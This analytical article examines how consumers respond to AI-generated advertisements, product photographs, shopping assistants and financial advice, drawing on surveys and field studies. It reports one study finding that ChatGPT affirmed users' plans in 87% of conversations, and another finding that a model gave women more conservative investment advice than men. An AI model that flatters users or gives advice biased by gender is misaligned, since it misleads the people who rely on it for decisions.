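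Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A nudification site run by a small company with an annual turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which its owners might regard as a business expense. Keeping such tools out of app stores and advertising may do more to reduce their use. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools, NewsIreland.EU reports.

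Nine of the ten leading sites were still reachable on the day the ban took effect. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned that check. One day is too short to judge a law, and repeating the count in six months would be more informative, particularly if it also included new sites, since users can easily switch sites.

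## Advertisements and product photographs

Unlike performers on subscription sites, who sell the pictures themselves, most businesses use pictures to sell something else. Those pictures can advertise a product or show customers what they are ordering. A furniture shop might use an image generator to make an advertisement in which a family sleeps on a sofa floating down a river, then use the same generator to make the picture on the sofa's order page.

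An invented scene in an advertisement doesn't mislead people much, because they know that advertisers hire actors to play happy families and polish the apples they photograph. Nobody who sees an advertisement with a floating sofa expects the sofa to float. But customers treat the picture on the order page as evidence of what they will receive. If it shows three cushions and the sofa has two, they will get something they didn't choose.

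Some pictures are both advertisements and product photographs. A shoe advertisement with a "buy now" button is staged, but it may also be the only picture of the shoe that a customer looks at before paying.

### What people say about AI-made advertisements

In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 49% of US adults took a negative view of AI-made advertisements, 19% took a positive view and 32% were neutral. Answers depended heavily on what the AI was used for. With clear disclosure, 75% accepted its use for early drafts and 53% for the final advertisement, but 62% still found it unacceptable for creating people or voices.

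The 49% of adults who were negative about AI advertising and the 75% who accepted AI for drafts add up to 124%, so at least 24% of adults belong to both groups. That means at least about half of the critics don't mind if an agency uses AI to sketch ideas. Since 62% reject AI-made people and voices, at least 13% of adults reject them without having a negative view of AI advertising in general. An advertiser who replaces a generated family with a real one might therefore win over some people who don't otherwise object to AI.

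Gallup didn't report why respondents object to generated people. They may be thinking of the actors who lost the work, as many filmgoers seem to. They may also object because a person in an advertisement often vouches for the product, and a generated woman can't truthfully say that a cream cleared up her skin. Licensing a digital replica from an actor would help with the first objection but not the second.

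Gartner reported in March 2026 that 50% of consumers preferred brands that avoid generative AI in content meant for consumers, close to Gallup's 49%.

Advertising executives seem to overestimate how much young consumers like AI-generated advertisements. The IAB (2026), the trade association for digital advertising in the US, reported that 82% of executives believed young consumers felt positive about these advertisements, while only 45% of those consumers did. The text of Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026), however, describes young consumers as less hostile than executives assume, which contradicts its own headline and the IAB's figures.

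The IAB subtracts one figure from the other and describes a gap of 37 points, but one is a share of executives and the other is a share of consumers, so the gap doesn't show how far executives misjudged consumers' opinions. If every executive had guessed that 55% of young people liked these advertisements, each would have been off by only ten points. Yet 100% of executives would have said that young consumers felt positive, and the IAB's method would have produced a gap of 55 points.

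The executives were partly right, since positive answers outnumbered negative ones in the IAB's consumer sample. Among Gen Z consumers (aged 16 to 27), 39% felt negative, as did 20% of Millennials (28 to 43). The IAB surveyed people who engage with advertisements, which may be why they were more positive than Gallup's young adults.

The IAB also says that the gap has widened by five points, from 32 in 2024, but a change that small could easily be chance because both surveys had small samples. The earlier one covered 75 executives and 300 consumers, and the later one covered 104 executives and 505 consumers. The safest conclusion is that executives are too optimistic, by an unknown amount.

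### What people click on

People who dislike AI-made advertisements may still click on them. The best field evidence comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating images and captions. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed the clicks that followed.

The advertisements with AI-generated images got clicks on 0.76% of views, compared with 0.65% for those with human-made images. But advertisers choose where to use AI, and they might use it more for products that attract clicks anyway. Exner and colleagues therefore compared 4,633 "sibling" advertisements from 202 advertisers. Siblings are advertisements that the same advertiser created on the same day for the same product and campaign, some with AI images and some without.

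Among sibling ads, the advantage disappeared. The AI images got about 4% fewer clicks, though the true difference could plausibly range from 13% fewer to 6% more.

The average combines AI images that looked AI-made with those that didn't, and the two groups had different click rates. Exner and colleagues had five online workers judge whether each image looked AI-made, without telling them its origin. The table shows the unadjusted share of views that led to a click. It counts images the workers were unsure about as not looking AI-made.

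| | Didn't look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Images that looked AI-made did worse in both rows, and human-made images that people took for AI did worst. After adjusting for differences between campaigns and for visual features such as colour, AI images that looked definitely human-made got about a third more clicks than human-made images that looked equally human-made. This advantage shrank as the images looked more artificial and disappeared just past the middle of the scale. The typical AI image was rated near the middle, which is why the average difference was so small.

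Exner and colleagues conclude that consumers penalize images they suspect of being AI-generated. That may be right, but garish colours or garbled lettering can make a picture look AI-made, and people might ignore an ugly advertisement whoever made it. Their adjustment for visual features helps, but no list of features covers everything that makes a picture look wrong.

Strong, warm colours and visible text made images look AI-generated, while larger faces and a more attractive overall look made them seem human-made. The AI images were more colourful than the human-made ones, so advertisers could easily try turning down the colour. Less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones did, presumably because their own pictures were worse.

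These data come from fairly unglamorous advertising. The advertisements shown in *AI in disguise*, conference slides by the same team (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues), include one headlined "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" A perfume company's customers may respond differently. The image model, Stable Diffusion 2, is also very old now. According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, a later version of the paper tested models from 2024 and 2025, and people still recognized some of their more convincing images as artificial.

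In campaigns that aimed at sales, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in how many clicks led to a purchase, though the estimate was imprecise.

None of the Taboola advertisements disclosed whether AI had made them, so the clicks don't show how people respond when they know an advertisement is AI-generated. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarizes experiments that included a label. Advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%.

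Suppose a human-made advertisement gets 1,000 clicks. At best, the AI version would get 1,190 without a label. If a label reduces that by 31.5%, the AI version would get about 815, fewer than the human-made one. This assumes that a label reduces clicks on the best AI advertisements as much as on the others, which may be wrong.

The fall in clicks is surprising given what people told the IAB. Agile Brand Guide's *IAB and Sonata* reports that 36% of the young consumers said they would be more likely to buy something if they knew that AI had created the advertisement, and 37% said it would make no difference. Most of the remaining 27% would presumably be less likely to buy. If that 27% stopped clicking and nobody else changed, clicks would fall by 27%, which is close to the NYU figure. So the two results conflict mainly over the 36%. It seems unlikely that a "made with AI" label makes a third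 of young people more likely to buy a pair of trainers, and they may have been expressing approval of honesty about the use of AI.

When people recognize AI without a label, the effect seems to be milder. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared advertisements by language models with human ones and found that preference for an AI-generated advertisement fell by 21.2% when participants correctly identified it. Of those who recognized the AI version, 50.3% still preferred it, which is effectively a tie, although the paper treats it as a win for AI. As with the *Super Mario Bros.* levels, some participants may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked the advertisement. People aged 18 to 24 guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 48% for those aged 65 and over, so a brand with young customers should expect them to notice.

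AI-assisted advertisements have shown smaller effects. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by pairs of people with advertisements made by people working with an AI agent. The advertisements ran on the social network X for 20 days and received 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds had almost the same click rate. In the NYU research, using AI to modify a human-made advertisement also didn't significantly improve its performance.

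### How an advertisement can test well and still harm the brand

Ipsos and two members of Syracuse University's communications faculty tested 20 advertisements for ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, with about 3,000 Americans. For each brand, they used an existing human-made advertisement and had AI make another from the same brief, handling everything from the concept to the finished film (Syracuse University, *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact*, 2026).

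On a measure that Ipsos uses to predict short-term sales, the human-made advertisements averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI ones 5 points below it. The AI advertisements were probably just a bit worse. Hostility to AI can't easily explain the gap, because only 13% of people who saw an AI advertisement were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, and the same share suspected AI when they saw a human-made one.

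By the same token, people presumably made some of the AI-looking advertisements that 79% of Gallup's respondents recalled from the past month.

Syracuse University reports that AI did best with simple briefs about a product and struggled with storytelling and emotion. That is plausible, but the study's strongest pair, for Cheerios, does not fit it well, because the brief was "deeply human" and both versions scored well. With only ten pairs, one good advertisement can change the pattern. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AI, because a brand had already chosen to pay for each human-made advertisement, and some viewers may have remembered them fondly.

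An AI advertisement can do well in a test like this and still draw public criticism. In November 2024, Coca-Cola released an AI-generated remake of its 1995 Christmas advertisement. Ordinary viewers rated it very highly in a test by the research firm System1, but artists and many others attacked it online as soulless. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated film about everything that goes wrong at Christmas, and withdrew it within days after many complaints.

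Part of the explanation is that test viewers and the public have different information. Test viewers normally see only the advertisement. After its release, the company announces that AI made it or somebody works that out, and many people read the criticism before they see the advertisement. The test therefore measures the reaction to the pictures, while the public is reacting to the company's decision to use AI.

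Tests are also bad at detecting an angry minority like the one that attacked *Ice Cream Man*. If 2% of viewers would be furious to learn that a brand had used AI, a test with 300 people would include about six of them. Even if the researchers told them about the AI, they would barely affect the average. Outside the test, some of the angry viewers may be illustrators or actors with their own followings.

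The way an advertisement is made can also contradict its message. A company that makes a Christmas film about togetherness without actors or a camera crew is easy to mock, but a film about a discount on tyres doesn't have this problem. The test measures whether viewers feel warmly towards the lorries, and they may well do so until they learn how the company made them.

The usual scores predict sales over the next few weeks, but a brand's reputation builds up over decades. People who think slightly less of a soft drink may go on buying it for some time, so the scores could miss the damage to its reputation.

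The harm is easy to overstate, though. Coca-Cola made another AI-generated Christmas film in 2025, so the company evidently didn't think the first had done it much harm. McDonald's withdrew its film, but people had complained about its gloomy view of Christmas as well as the AI, so a human-made version might have annoyed them too. Counting angry posts can't show how much harm either company suffered, because it leaves out everyone who saw the film and wasn't bothered by it.

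Before broadcasting an advertisement made with AI, a brand could measure the risk by telling only half of its test viewers about the AI, much as Abel and Johnson did with their story. The researchers should mainly ask what viewers think of the company, rather than the advertisement, and ask again a few weeks later, since irritation fades. If the informed group thinks less of the company, the brand can compare that loss with the money it would save on production.

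### What shoppers want from a product photograph

In usability tests by Baymard, 56% of users began by exploring the images when they opened a product page (Scott, 2020, *25% of E-Commerce Sites Don’t Have Product Images with Sufficient Resolution*). Shoppers also look for pictures that the seller didn't take. *Always Integrate Social Media Visuals on the Product Page for Relevant Products* (Galante, 2024) reports that photographs from past buyers were critical in making users confident about what they were considering, which suggests that shoppers want more than an attractive picture.

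In Baymard's survey, 60% of shoppers said that AI-generated product images would make them less confident about buying, and only 18% didn't mind at all, according to the Chinese trade site RFID世界网's *六成消费者反感AI商品图* (2026). Baymard's Christian Holst says shoppers check colour, fit, texture and size. An image generated without reference to the actual product can get all four wrong, which helps to explain the shoppers' lack of confidence.

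Most accounts of the survey apply the 60% figure to shoppers who know that an image is AI-generated, but gen-ai.news' *AI-Generated Product Photos Are Putting Off Online Shoppers, Study Finds* (2026) describes photographs that appear to be AI-generated. If appearance is enough to put shoppers off, a shop can lose customers over a real photograph that it has retouched too heavily. The Taboola data suggest that this happens with advertisements, where human-made images that looked AI-generated got the fewest clicks.

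The survey measures the tolerance shoppers report, and shoppers who feel less confident don't necessarily leave. A shopper who is unsure about a $12 mug may buy it anyway, but for a $900 coat she may look for a shop with better pictures.

Several companies that sell technology or services connected with AI have published surveys of their own, and their results need some care:

- Stylitics' *Do Shoppers Trust AI-Generated Product Images?* comes from a vendor that works with fashion retailers, which surveyed 411 shoppers. Its companion article, *On-Model AI Imagery in Fashion*, reports that 60% reacted positively or neutrally to AI images, and that 71% saw little or no difference between real and AI-generated ones.
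- Auros.ai, which calls itself "the human network behind AI", surveyed 4,000 adults, including 1,000 Australians. According to Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust*, 59% of the Australians didn't trust products advertised with AI to match their description, and 44% were less likely to buy them.
- Photoroom, which sells photo-editing software, found that 31% of UK consumers trust a brand less when its marketing is visibly AI-generated (IT Brief UK's *UK shoppers wary of AI product images, survey finds* (2026)).

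Stylitics' 60% and Baymard's 60% seem to conflict. Stylitics' figure combines neutral and positive shoppers, and its questions were about fashion. It is reasonable to give Baymard's result more weight because its sample of 2,273 was more than five times as large, although Baymard also sells advice to online shops.

The vendors' specific findings are more useful than their totals. In the Stylitics survey, 55% said they would feel more comfortable buying from AI-generated photographs if the shop had a clear returns policy. This fits the idea that people tolerate AI more when they can undo a mistake. It also suggests that shops can reassure buyers without changing the pictures, though free returns are expensive for a shop whose pictures are wrong.

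In the Auros.ai survey, 42% of Australians said they had felt duped by AI product advertising. Some may have been misled by an ordinary photograph, because they usually can't tell AI images from photographs. But a customer who receives a disappointing rug and blames AI will also distrust the next shop's pictures, including accurate ones.

The fashion company Mango has gone further than most. Stylitics reports that it replaced the main photographs on its product pages with AI-generated pictures of models wearing its clothes, rather than generating only background scenes. These pictures combine the two things that people like least: they show generated people, which 62% of Gallup's respondents rejected in advertisements, and shoppers use them to judge how a garment fits.

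Fit is harder to show accurately than colour or buttons. Even if a generated picture of someone wearing a real coat gets those exactly right, the way the cloth hangs from her shoulders and where the hem falls are made up. A shopper deciding between two sizes is looking at exactly those details. The shop could reduce the problem by photographing the coat on a real person and changing only her face or the background. That would probably satisfy a shopper who cares about fit, but not one who objects to invented people.

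### A real sofa in an invented room

RFID世界网 reports that Baymard recommends putting real photographs first and using AI to add backgrounds and scenes from everyday life. This advice is mostly good but can go wrong, and a sofa is an example of both.

A shop might photograph a grey sofa in its warehouse and have a model replace the background with a living room that has a rug and a view of a park. The picture is still good evidence of the sofa's fabric, seams and leg shape, because the camera recorded them. Nobody expects the rug or the view to come with the sofa. A customer who learns that the room is AI-generated has little reason to feel cheated, since the shop would otherwise have photographed the sofa in a rented studio with borrowed props.

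But some shoppers also use the pictured room to judge whether furniture will fit. In the Baymard Institute's survey of 1,598 US furniture shoppers, 38% relied on pictures of the item in a furnished setting for this, compared with 49% who relied on written dimensions and 42% who relied on pictures marked with dimensions. A generated room can mislead these shoppers even if the picture shows the furniture itself accurately.

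For example, the sofa is 220 cm wide and an ordinary door is about 80 cm, so the sofa should look 2.75 times as wide as a door at the same distance. If the model draws the door too large, the sofa may look only 2.2 times as wide. A shopper who judges the sofa's width by the door will then estimate 176 cm (2.2 × 80) and conclude that it fits her 190 cm alcove. A golden sunset through an invented window may also make a grey sofa look beige if the software adjusts the sofa to match the light.

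The shop can prevent both mistakes. It can keep a real object of known size, such as a chair, in the photograph and check the size of the generated furniture against it. It should also compare the sofa before and after editing, since some tools redraw the whole picture and subtly change the stitching. A second picture with the measurements written on it would help the shopper with the alcove more than careful editing would.

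If the shop never photographs the sofa and instead asks a model for "a grey three-seat sofa with oak legs", the image may be lovely but, like the generated bowl of ramen, may not match the real thing. The arms may be too thin and the fabric too smooth. Giving the model a few phone pictures of the sofa would bring the image closer, but someone would still have to check every visible detail against the real sofa, and that person could have taken a proper photograph instead.

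If a sofa comes in twelve fabrics, the shop could photograph one and use AI to recolour it for the other eleven. The shape would stay accurate, but the colours would depend on how carefully the shop matched them to fabric samples. This is safer for plain cotton than for velvet, whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. Many furniture sellers have long used computer-rendered pictures, which people sometimes confuse with generative AI. A rendering made from the sofa's design files uses its actual measurements, whereas an AI-generated image only approximates them.

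Returns may reduce what a shop saves by using a generated picture instead of a photograph. If the picture saves $400 and each returned sofa costs the shop $200 in transport and cleaning, two extra returns use up the whole saving. The shop is more likely to save money with a generated picture of a $12 mug, which customers rarely send back, although those who keep a disappointing mug may not buy from the shop again.

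Click counts won't reveal that an AI-generated advertisement misrepresents the product, and they may even hide it. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* notes that some of the fully AI-generated advertisements in the NYU research showed changed product designs. In a field study on Google's advertising network, the fully generated advertisements got 19% more clicks, while those in which AI had altered only parts, such as the background, did no better than the originals and sometimes did worse. A model that is free to improve the product can make a more tempting picture, but this does harm if people then order the product expecting what the picture shows.

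A shop comparing real and generated pictures of a sofa should therefore show each to a random half of its visitors and count the sofas that customers keep. Suppose the real photograph leads to 100 orders and five returns, and the generated picture to 108 orders and 16 returns. The generated picture leads to more orders, but customers keep 92 sofas instead of 95, and the shop has to collect 11 more returns.

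## Shopping assistants, financial advice and large purchases

MediaPost's *Consumers Want AI To Shop For Them, Not Sell To Them* (2026) describes research published in September by the US advertising agency Net Conversion. The research found that consumers increasingly use AI to help them shop, but many say they lose trust in a brand if its advertisements look AI-made.

People who are wary of looking at AI-generated content are quite often willing to act on it. For example, a shopper may spend $900 because of a chatbot's answer, which is also AI-generated content.

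### Whose interest the AI serves

One explanation is that a shopping assistant is meant to help the shopper, while an advertisement is meant to help the seller. People do worry about whose interests AI serves. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. Its report, *AI Consumer Research*, found that 63% were highly concerned that AI in financial services would recommend things that benefit companies rather than them.

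Shoppers also seem to distinguish between assistants. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* reports that people see stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT as more objective than the assistants built into shops' websites. Among people who had used AI for shopping, 83% had used a stand-alone tool and 48% a shop's or brand's own assistant. However, that gap could be due to the range of products each tool covers, since ChatGPT can compare kettles from many shops, while Walmart's assistant is there to sell the ones Walmart stocks.

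Shoppers' control over the exchange may matter as much as whose interest the assistant serves. A shopper opens the chatbot when she wants it, asks her own question and can ignore the answer, whereas she sees an advertisement without asking for it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give all participants the same assistant and recommendation, and tell half of them that the assistant earns a commission. The commission should put people off if they care mainly about whose interest the assistant serves, but make little difference if they care mainly about control.

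People may also be poor judges of whether an assistant serves their interests. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT and some with another participant. The more an adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was (the correlation was about −0.4 for both ChatGPT and human advisers). ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. A shop's assistant could therefore seem to serve customers' interests just by praising their taste.

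### From finding a product to paying for it

In April 2026, L.E.K. asked 19,122 US consumers about their purchases in the previous three months. About 30% had used AI to research, compare or decide. L.E.K. then questioned 2,650 AI users in more detail. The table compares their answers with two surveys of consumers in general, one by the analytics company Contentsquare, which questioned 1,300 Americans in November 2025, and one by Salsify, which sells software to brands.

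| Step | Where AI users used it, L.E.K. Consulting | What consumers in general accept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | 19% | 38% trust AI for general research (Contentsquare) |
| Comparing and narrowing down | 53% | 16% rely on AI to compare products side by side (Contentsquare) |
| Choosing | 21% | 14% trust an AI recommendation alone enough to buy (Salsify) |
| Paying | 8% | 30% would let an AI agent complete a purchase (Contentsquare) |

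The L.E.K. figures break down people's current use of AI, so the 8% for paying doesn't mean that the other 92% refuse. The last column mixes what people do with what they say they would do, which is probably why more people would let an AI agent (a program that can act as well as answer) pay for something than rely on AI to compare products such as toasters.

The gap between what consumers say they accept and what they do is widest for payments. Only 8% of L.E.K.'s AI users had ever completed a purchase entirely through an agent, which is between 2% and 3% of all the consumers it surveyed (0.30 × 8%). Stated tolerance is therefore about ten times as high as actual use. Some of the 30% have presumably had no opportunity, because links between agents and shops' checkouts are still being built. Others may change their minds when they have to give the agent their card number.

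Answers to questions about agents also vary widely. In Accenture's *Consumer Pulse Research 2026* (2026), 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. This may reflect less trust in agents than it suggests, because many people wouldn't let their best friend choose something like shoes for them.

In the L.E.K. survey, 94% of AI users checked what the AI told them before buying, most often with a search engine (48%), reviews (47%) or the shop's own website (41%). BriefGlance's *Beyond Impulse* (2026) reports Net Conversion's finding that 57% of AI users consult more sources than they used to. Net Conversion also found that 64% of consumers use AI to research purchases, up from 45% a year earlier. L.E.K.'s figure was 30%, perhaps because Net Conversion limited its January 2026 survey to people under 65 with household incomes of at least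 $50,000.

Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). They may do so without distrusting the assistant. Someone who asks for five kettle suggestions and buys one kettle has rejected 80% of the suggestions and may still be happy with the service. Regret is better evidence of a problem, and *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that some shoppers regret following the advice.

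People seem to be least keen on AI when something has gone wrong. Toneguzzi's article on Baymard's survey was headlined "Shoppers Want AI to Help Them Shop, Not to Fix Their Problems". In the FCA's survey, 59% were highly concerned that AI would leave them unable to discuss their finances with a real person. Both explanations for the September contrast predict this reluctance. When a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle, the chatbot represents the shop, whose interests conflict with hers, and she can't switch to a different chatbot.

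### Why visitors sent by AI tools buy more often

Adobe's software tracks visits to many US shopping sites, so the company can see what people do after they click a link in a chatbot. According to Adobe's *Q3 AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026), these visitors were 54% more likely to buy something in May 2026 than visitors from elsewhere, and each visit brought in 53% more revenue. Their average order was therefore about the same size as other visitors' (1.53 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 0.99). By July the difference in buying rates had grown to 60%, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*.

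This doesn't show that chatbots persuade people to buy. Suppose 100 people are interested in a tent. Without a chatbot, all of them visit the shop's page and three buy the tent, a buying rate of 3%. With a chatbot, 40 of them learn that the tent is too heavy to carry and never visit the page. The same three people buy it, but they are now three out of 60 visitors, so the buying rate rises to 5% without any extra sales.

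Adobe similarly suggests that these shoppers may have done more of their research before they arrive. L.E.K.'s survey offers some support for this, since 31% of AI users said they had largely decided what to buy before reaching a shop's site, up from 26% two years earlier.

However, Adobe found that visitors who came from AI tools in May stayed 53% longer than others and viewed 23% more pages. People who had already decided to buy should pay and leave, so these visitors seem to arrive interested but not yet convinced. In Adobe's July survey, 66% of consumers said they go to a brand's website to verify an AI recommendation, which would explain the extra reading.

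Earlier research also doesn't easily explain how quickly the figures changed. In May 2025, AI visitors bought at about half the rate of other visitors, so their relative rate has roughly tripled in a year. People were already using chatbots for research then. Adobe thinks the assistants have become better at finding relevant products. Many early users may also have been experimenting, while more recent ones are looking for something to buy.

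To learn whether chatbots bring it new sales, a shop should compare visitors referred by chatbots with people who searched for a product by its exact name, since both groups arrive with something in mind. L.E.K. puts AI referrals at less than 0.5% of visits so far to the sites it tracked, although this doesn't count people who ask a chatbot and then type in the shop's address.

### How many people ask chatbots about money

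Automated financial advice is older than chatbots. Robo-advisers, which ask customers a few set questions and then manage their investments by rule, can improve people's decisions, but they spread much more slowly than chatbots have. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, suggest that robo-advisers' limited ability to hold a conversation or offer emotional support may have held them back. The early experiments on distrust of algorithms would have predicted that people would distrust chatbots too. DRCF's *Understanding consumer use of generative AI*, early research for a group of UK regulators, found instead that trust varied with the use.

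Estimates of how many people now ask AI about money range from about one in six to more than half:

- In the FCA's survey, 16% of UK consumers currently used AI to help with at least one financial task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension.
- Fidelity found that 23% of UK retail investors used generative AI to support their decisions, including 36% of those aged 18 to 34 and 5% of those over 55 (International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*).
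- Choukhmane and colleagues found that 48% of their US respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months.
- The research agency behind STRAT7's *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* found that 55% of UK adults use AI for financial questions.

Much of the range probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what compound interest is has used AI for a financial question, but might not report using it to manage savings. The US respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its members may use AI more than average. The FCA's figure is the safest estimate of regular use in the UK, and the higher figures are better estimates of how many people have tried it.

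People mostly ask AI about ordinary financial matters. Among the US users, 49% had asked about saving, 49% about investing, 42% about budgeting and 35% about financial education. In the UK, 72% of those who used AI for financial tasks had it summarize or explain information, and 61% asked it what they should do. Twenty-four percent had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

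To test whether the advice is good, Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They adjusted these requests to fit simulated people of various ages and incomes, and submitted the adjusted requests to GPT-5.2. They then calculated what would happen to someone who followed the answers every year from age 22.

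The advice was mostly sensible. It moved people towards diversified funds and larger savings, and 84% of the answers mentioned keeping money easily accessible, usually as an emergency fund, which only 6% of people had mentioned. But people who had lost their jobs were advised to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and women were advised to hold less in shares than men. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the requests differed only in the stated gender, and the person asking could not have noticed it.

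### Do people follow the advice?

The FCA asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next. Across six products, from savings accounts to investments, between 62% and 80% compared the AI's advice with other information. Between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion, and no more than 6% ignored it. More people may have followed the suggestion than these figures show, because someone who checked it before following it might have ticked only the box for comparing.

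STRAT7 reports that AI users who had asked for investment guidance had invested an average of £2,350 based on an answer, though a few large investments may have raised that average well above what most of them invested. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 38% thought it fine to invest based on AI alone.

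People can trust an adviser more without being more likely to follow its advice. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to ChatGPT rated it nearly one standard deviation more trustworthy than others rated their human advisers. They gave the charity an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 among people who talked to a person and £30.40 among those who talked to nobody, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The amount people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave.

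The two kinds of adviser also recommended similar donations, about £36 on average. When the researchers asked ChatGPT outside a conversation, it gave the charity all £97 in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have adapted its suggestions to the people it was talking to. This limits what the experiment can show about financial advice, because generosity is a matter of values and most people already have a view on it. Someone who has no idea whether to overpay her mortgage is easier to influence.

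### What disclaimers do

Chatbots often add a warning that an answer may be wrong or isn't professional advice. In August 2026, Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* tested such warnings on 52 people, who gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no warning, and the others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

A language model drafted the texts on all three subjects. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.15 for the medical texts, 3.85 for the financial ones and 3.84 for those about AI.

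The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for bold text, 3.26 for a banner and 3.23 for small print. People who saw no disclaimer still gave an average of 3.12. They can't have been influenced by a warning they never saw, so the question evidently measured something else, perhaps a general feeling that they should be careful. It is therefore hard to conclude much about disclaimers from these answers.

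Todkar's title refers to disclaimers creating overconfidence, but the evidence is a handful of written comments. One participant felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible, and a larger experiment could test whether people who see a disclaimer are more likely to act on a wrong answer.

A warning that AI makes mistakes may also be the wrong one, because it doesn't correct people's false beliefs about consumer protection. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 73% already knew that AI makes mistakes, but 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation through the official schemes if it went wrong. In the larger survey, only 40% of people knew they would have no formal means of redress after taking investment advice from a general chatbot. People who used AI for their finances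 were worse informed, and 41% of them chose at least one wrong answer, compared with 21% of all respondents. Some of their tolerance therefore depends on protection that doesn't exist.

### Homes, cars and holidays

A home is the largest purchase most people make, and an altered picture of one can tempt buyers. California law treats brightening a picture differently from changing what it shows. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 723 has required estate agents who advertise a home with a digitally altered picture to say so and give buyers access to the original. Ordinary corrections to light, colour and cropping are exempt if they don't change how the property is represented.

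The law suits the way people use these pictures. A buyer who likes the staged living room can also look at the empty one, so the staging can help her imagine living there without hiding what the room actually looks like.

Since buyers normally visit a home before they pay, the number of viewings is a bad measure of whether they accept altered pictures. Suppose a flat advertised with altered pictures gets 12 viewings and one offer, and a similar flat with unaltered pictures gets eight viewings and one offer. The four extra viewings wasted people's time and annoyed some buyers without producing another offer. An agent should count offers per viewing, and ask people who didn't make an offer whether the flat looked as they expected.

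An AI-generated sea view may do more harm in a listing for a $900 holiday flat booking than in one for a $600,000 house, because renters usually pay before seeing the flat, while a house buyer will see the real view before signing.

Nevertheless, 71% of AI users in L.E.K.'s survey had used it for travel purchases, the highest share among 15 categories. Adobe found that the share of visits to US travel sites that came from AI had nearly tripled in a year. Visitors sent by AI were still less likely to book than other visitors, although the gap had narrowed by 67% since October 2024. On shopping sites, visitors sent by AI were no less likely to buy than others.

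One likely reason is that people take longer to decide on a trip than on a kettle. A couple may ask a chatbot about Lisbon, click through to a hotel's website, discuss it for several days and then go straight to the site to book. Adobe's data would then show the chatbot referral as a visit without a booking, and count the booking as non-AI traffic. So the lower rate isn't good evidence that travellers reject the advice.

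Cars come last in Contentsquare's survey, with 23% of consumers interested in AI guidance. Yet the FCA found that at least one in five people who had shopped for car finance had used AI to help. A chatbot can explain why a deal with low monthly payments may end with a large one, which the buyer can check in the contract, but it can't tell her whether a particular used car has been in a crash.

### Does tolerance fall as the stakes rise?

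Survey results seem to conflict on whether consumers' tolerance for AI falls steadily as the stakes of a purchase rise. Contentsquare found the most interest in AI guidance for electronics (55%) and travel (38%), and less for financial services (24%) and cars. In L.E.K.'s survey, financial products ranked third of the 15 categories, at 62%, and no category was below 47%.

The two surveys covered different groups and different questions. Contentsquare asked consumers in general where they would like guidance, and most of them weren't choosing a pension. L.E.K. looked only at AI users and adjusted for how often people buy in each category. People seem quite likely to ask AI for help once they have a difficult financial decision to make. The FCA's results are consistent with this. Around a third of people shopping for pensions or investments had used AI, as had nearly half of the small group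 seeking debt advice.

The best direct test is by Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. They gave 285 US adults financial dilemmas with recommendations attached, and varied how much the person in each dilemma stood to lose. High stakes increased participants' worry that the advice could do harm by 0.44 standard deviations, but reduced trust by only about 0.11 and willingness to follow the advice by about 0.16. Those averages also include advice labelled as coming from a financial planner or an online community, so the reductions may reflect caution about advice in general.

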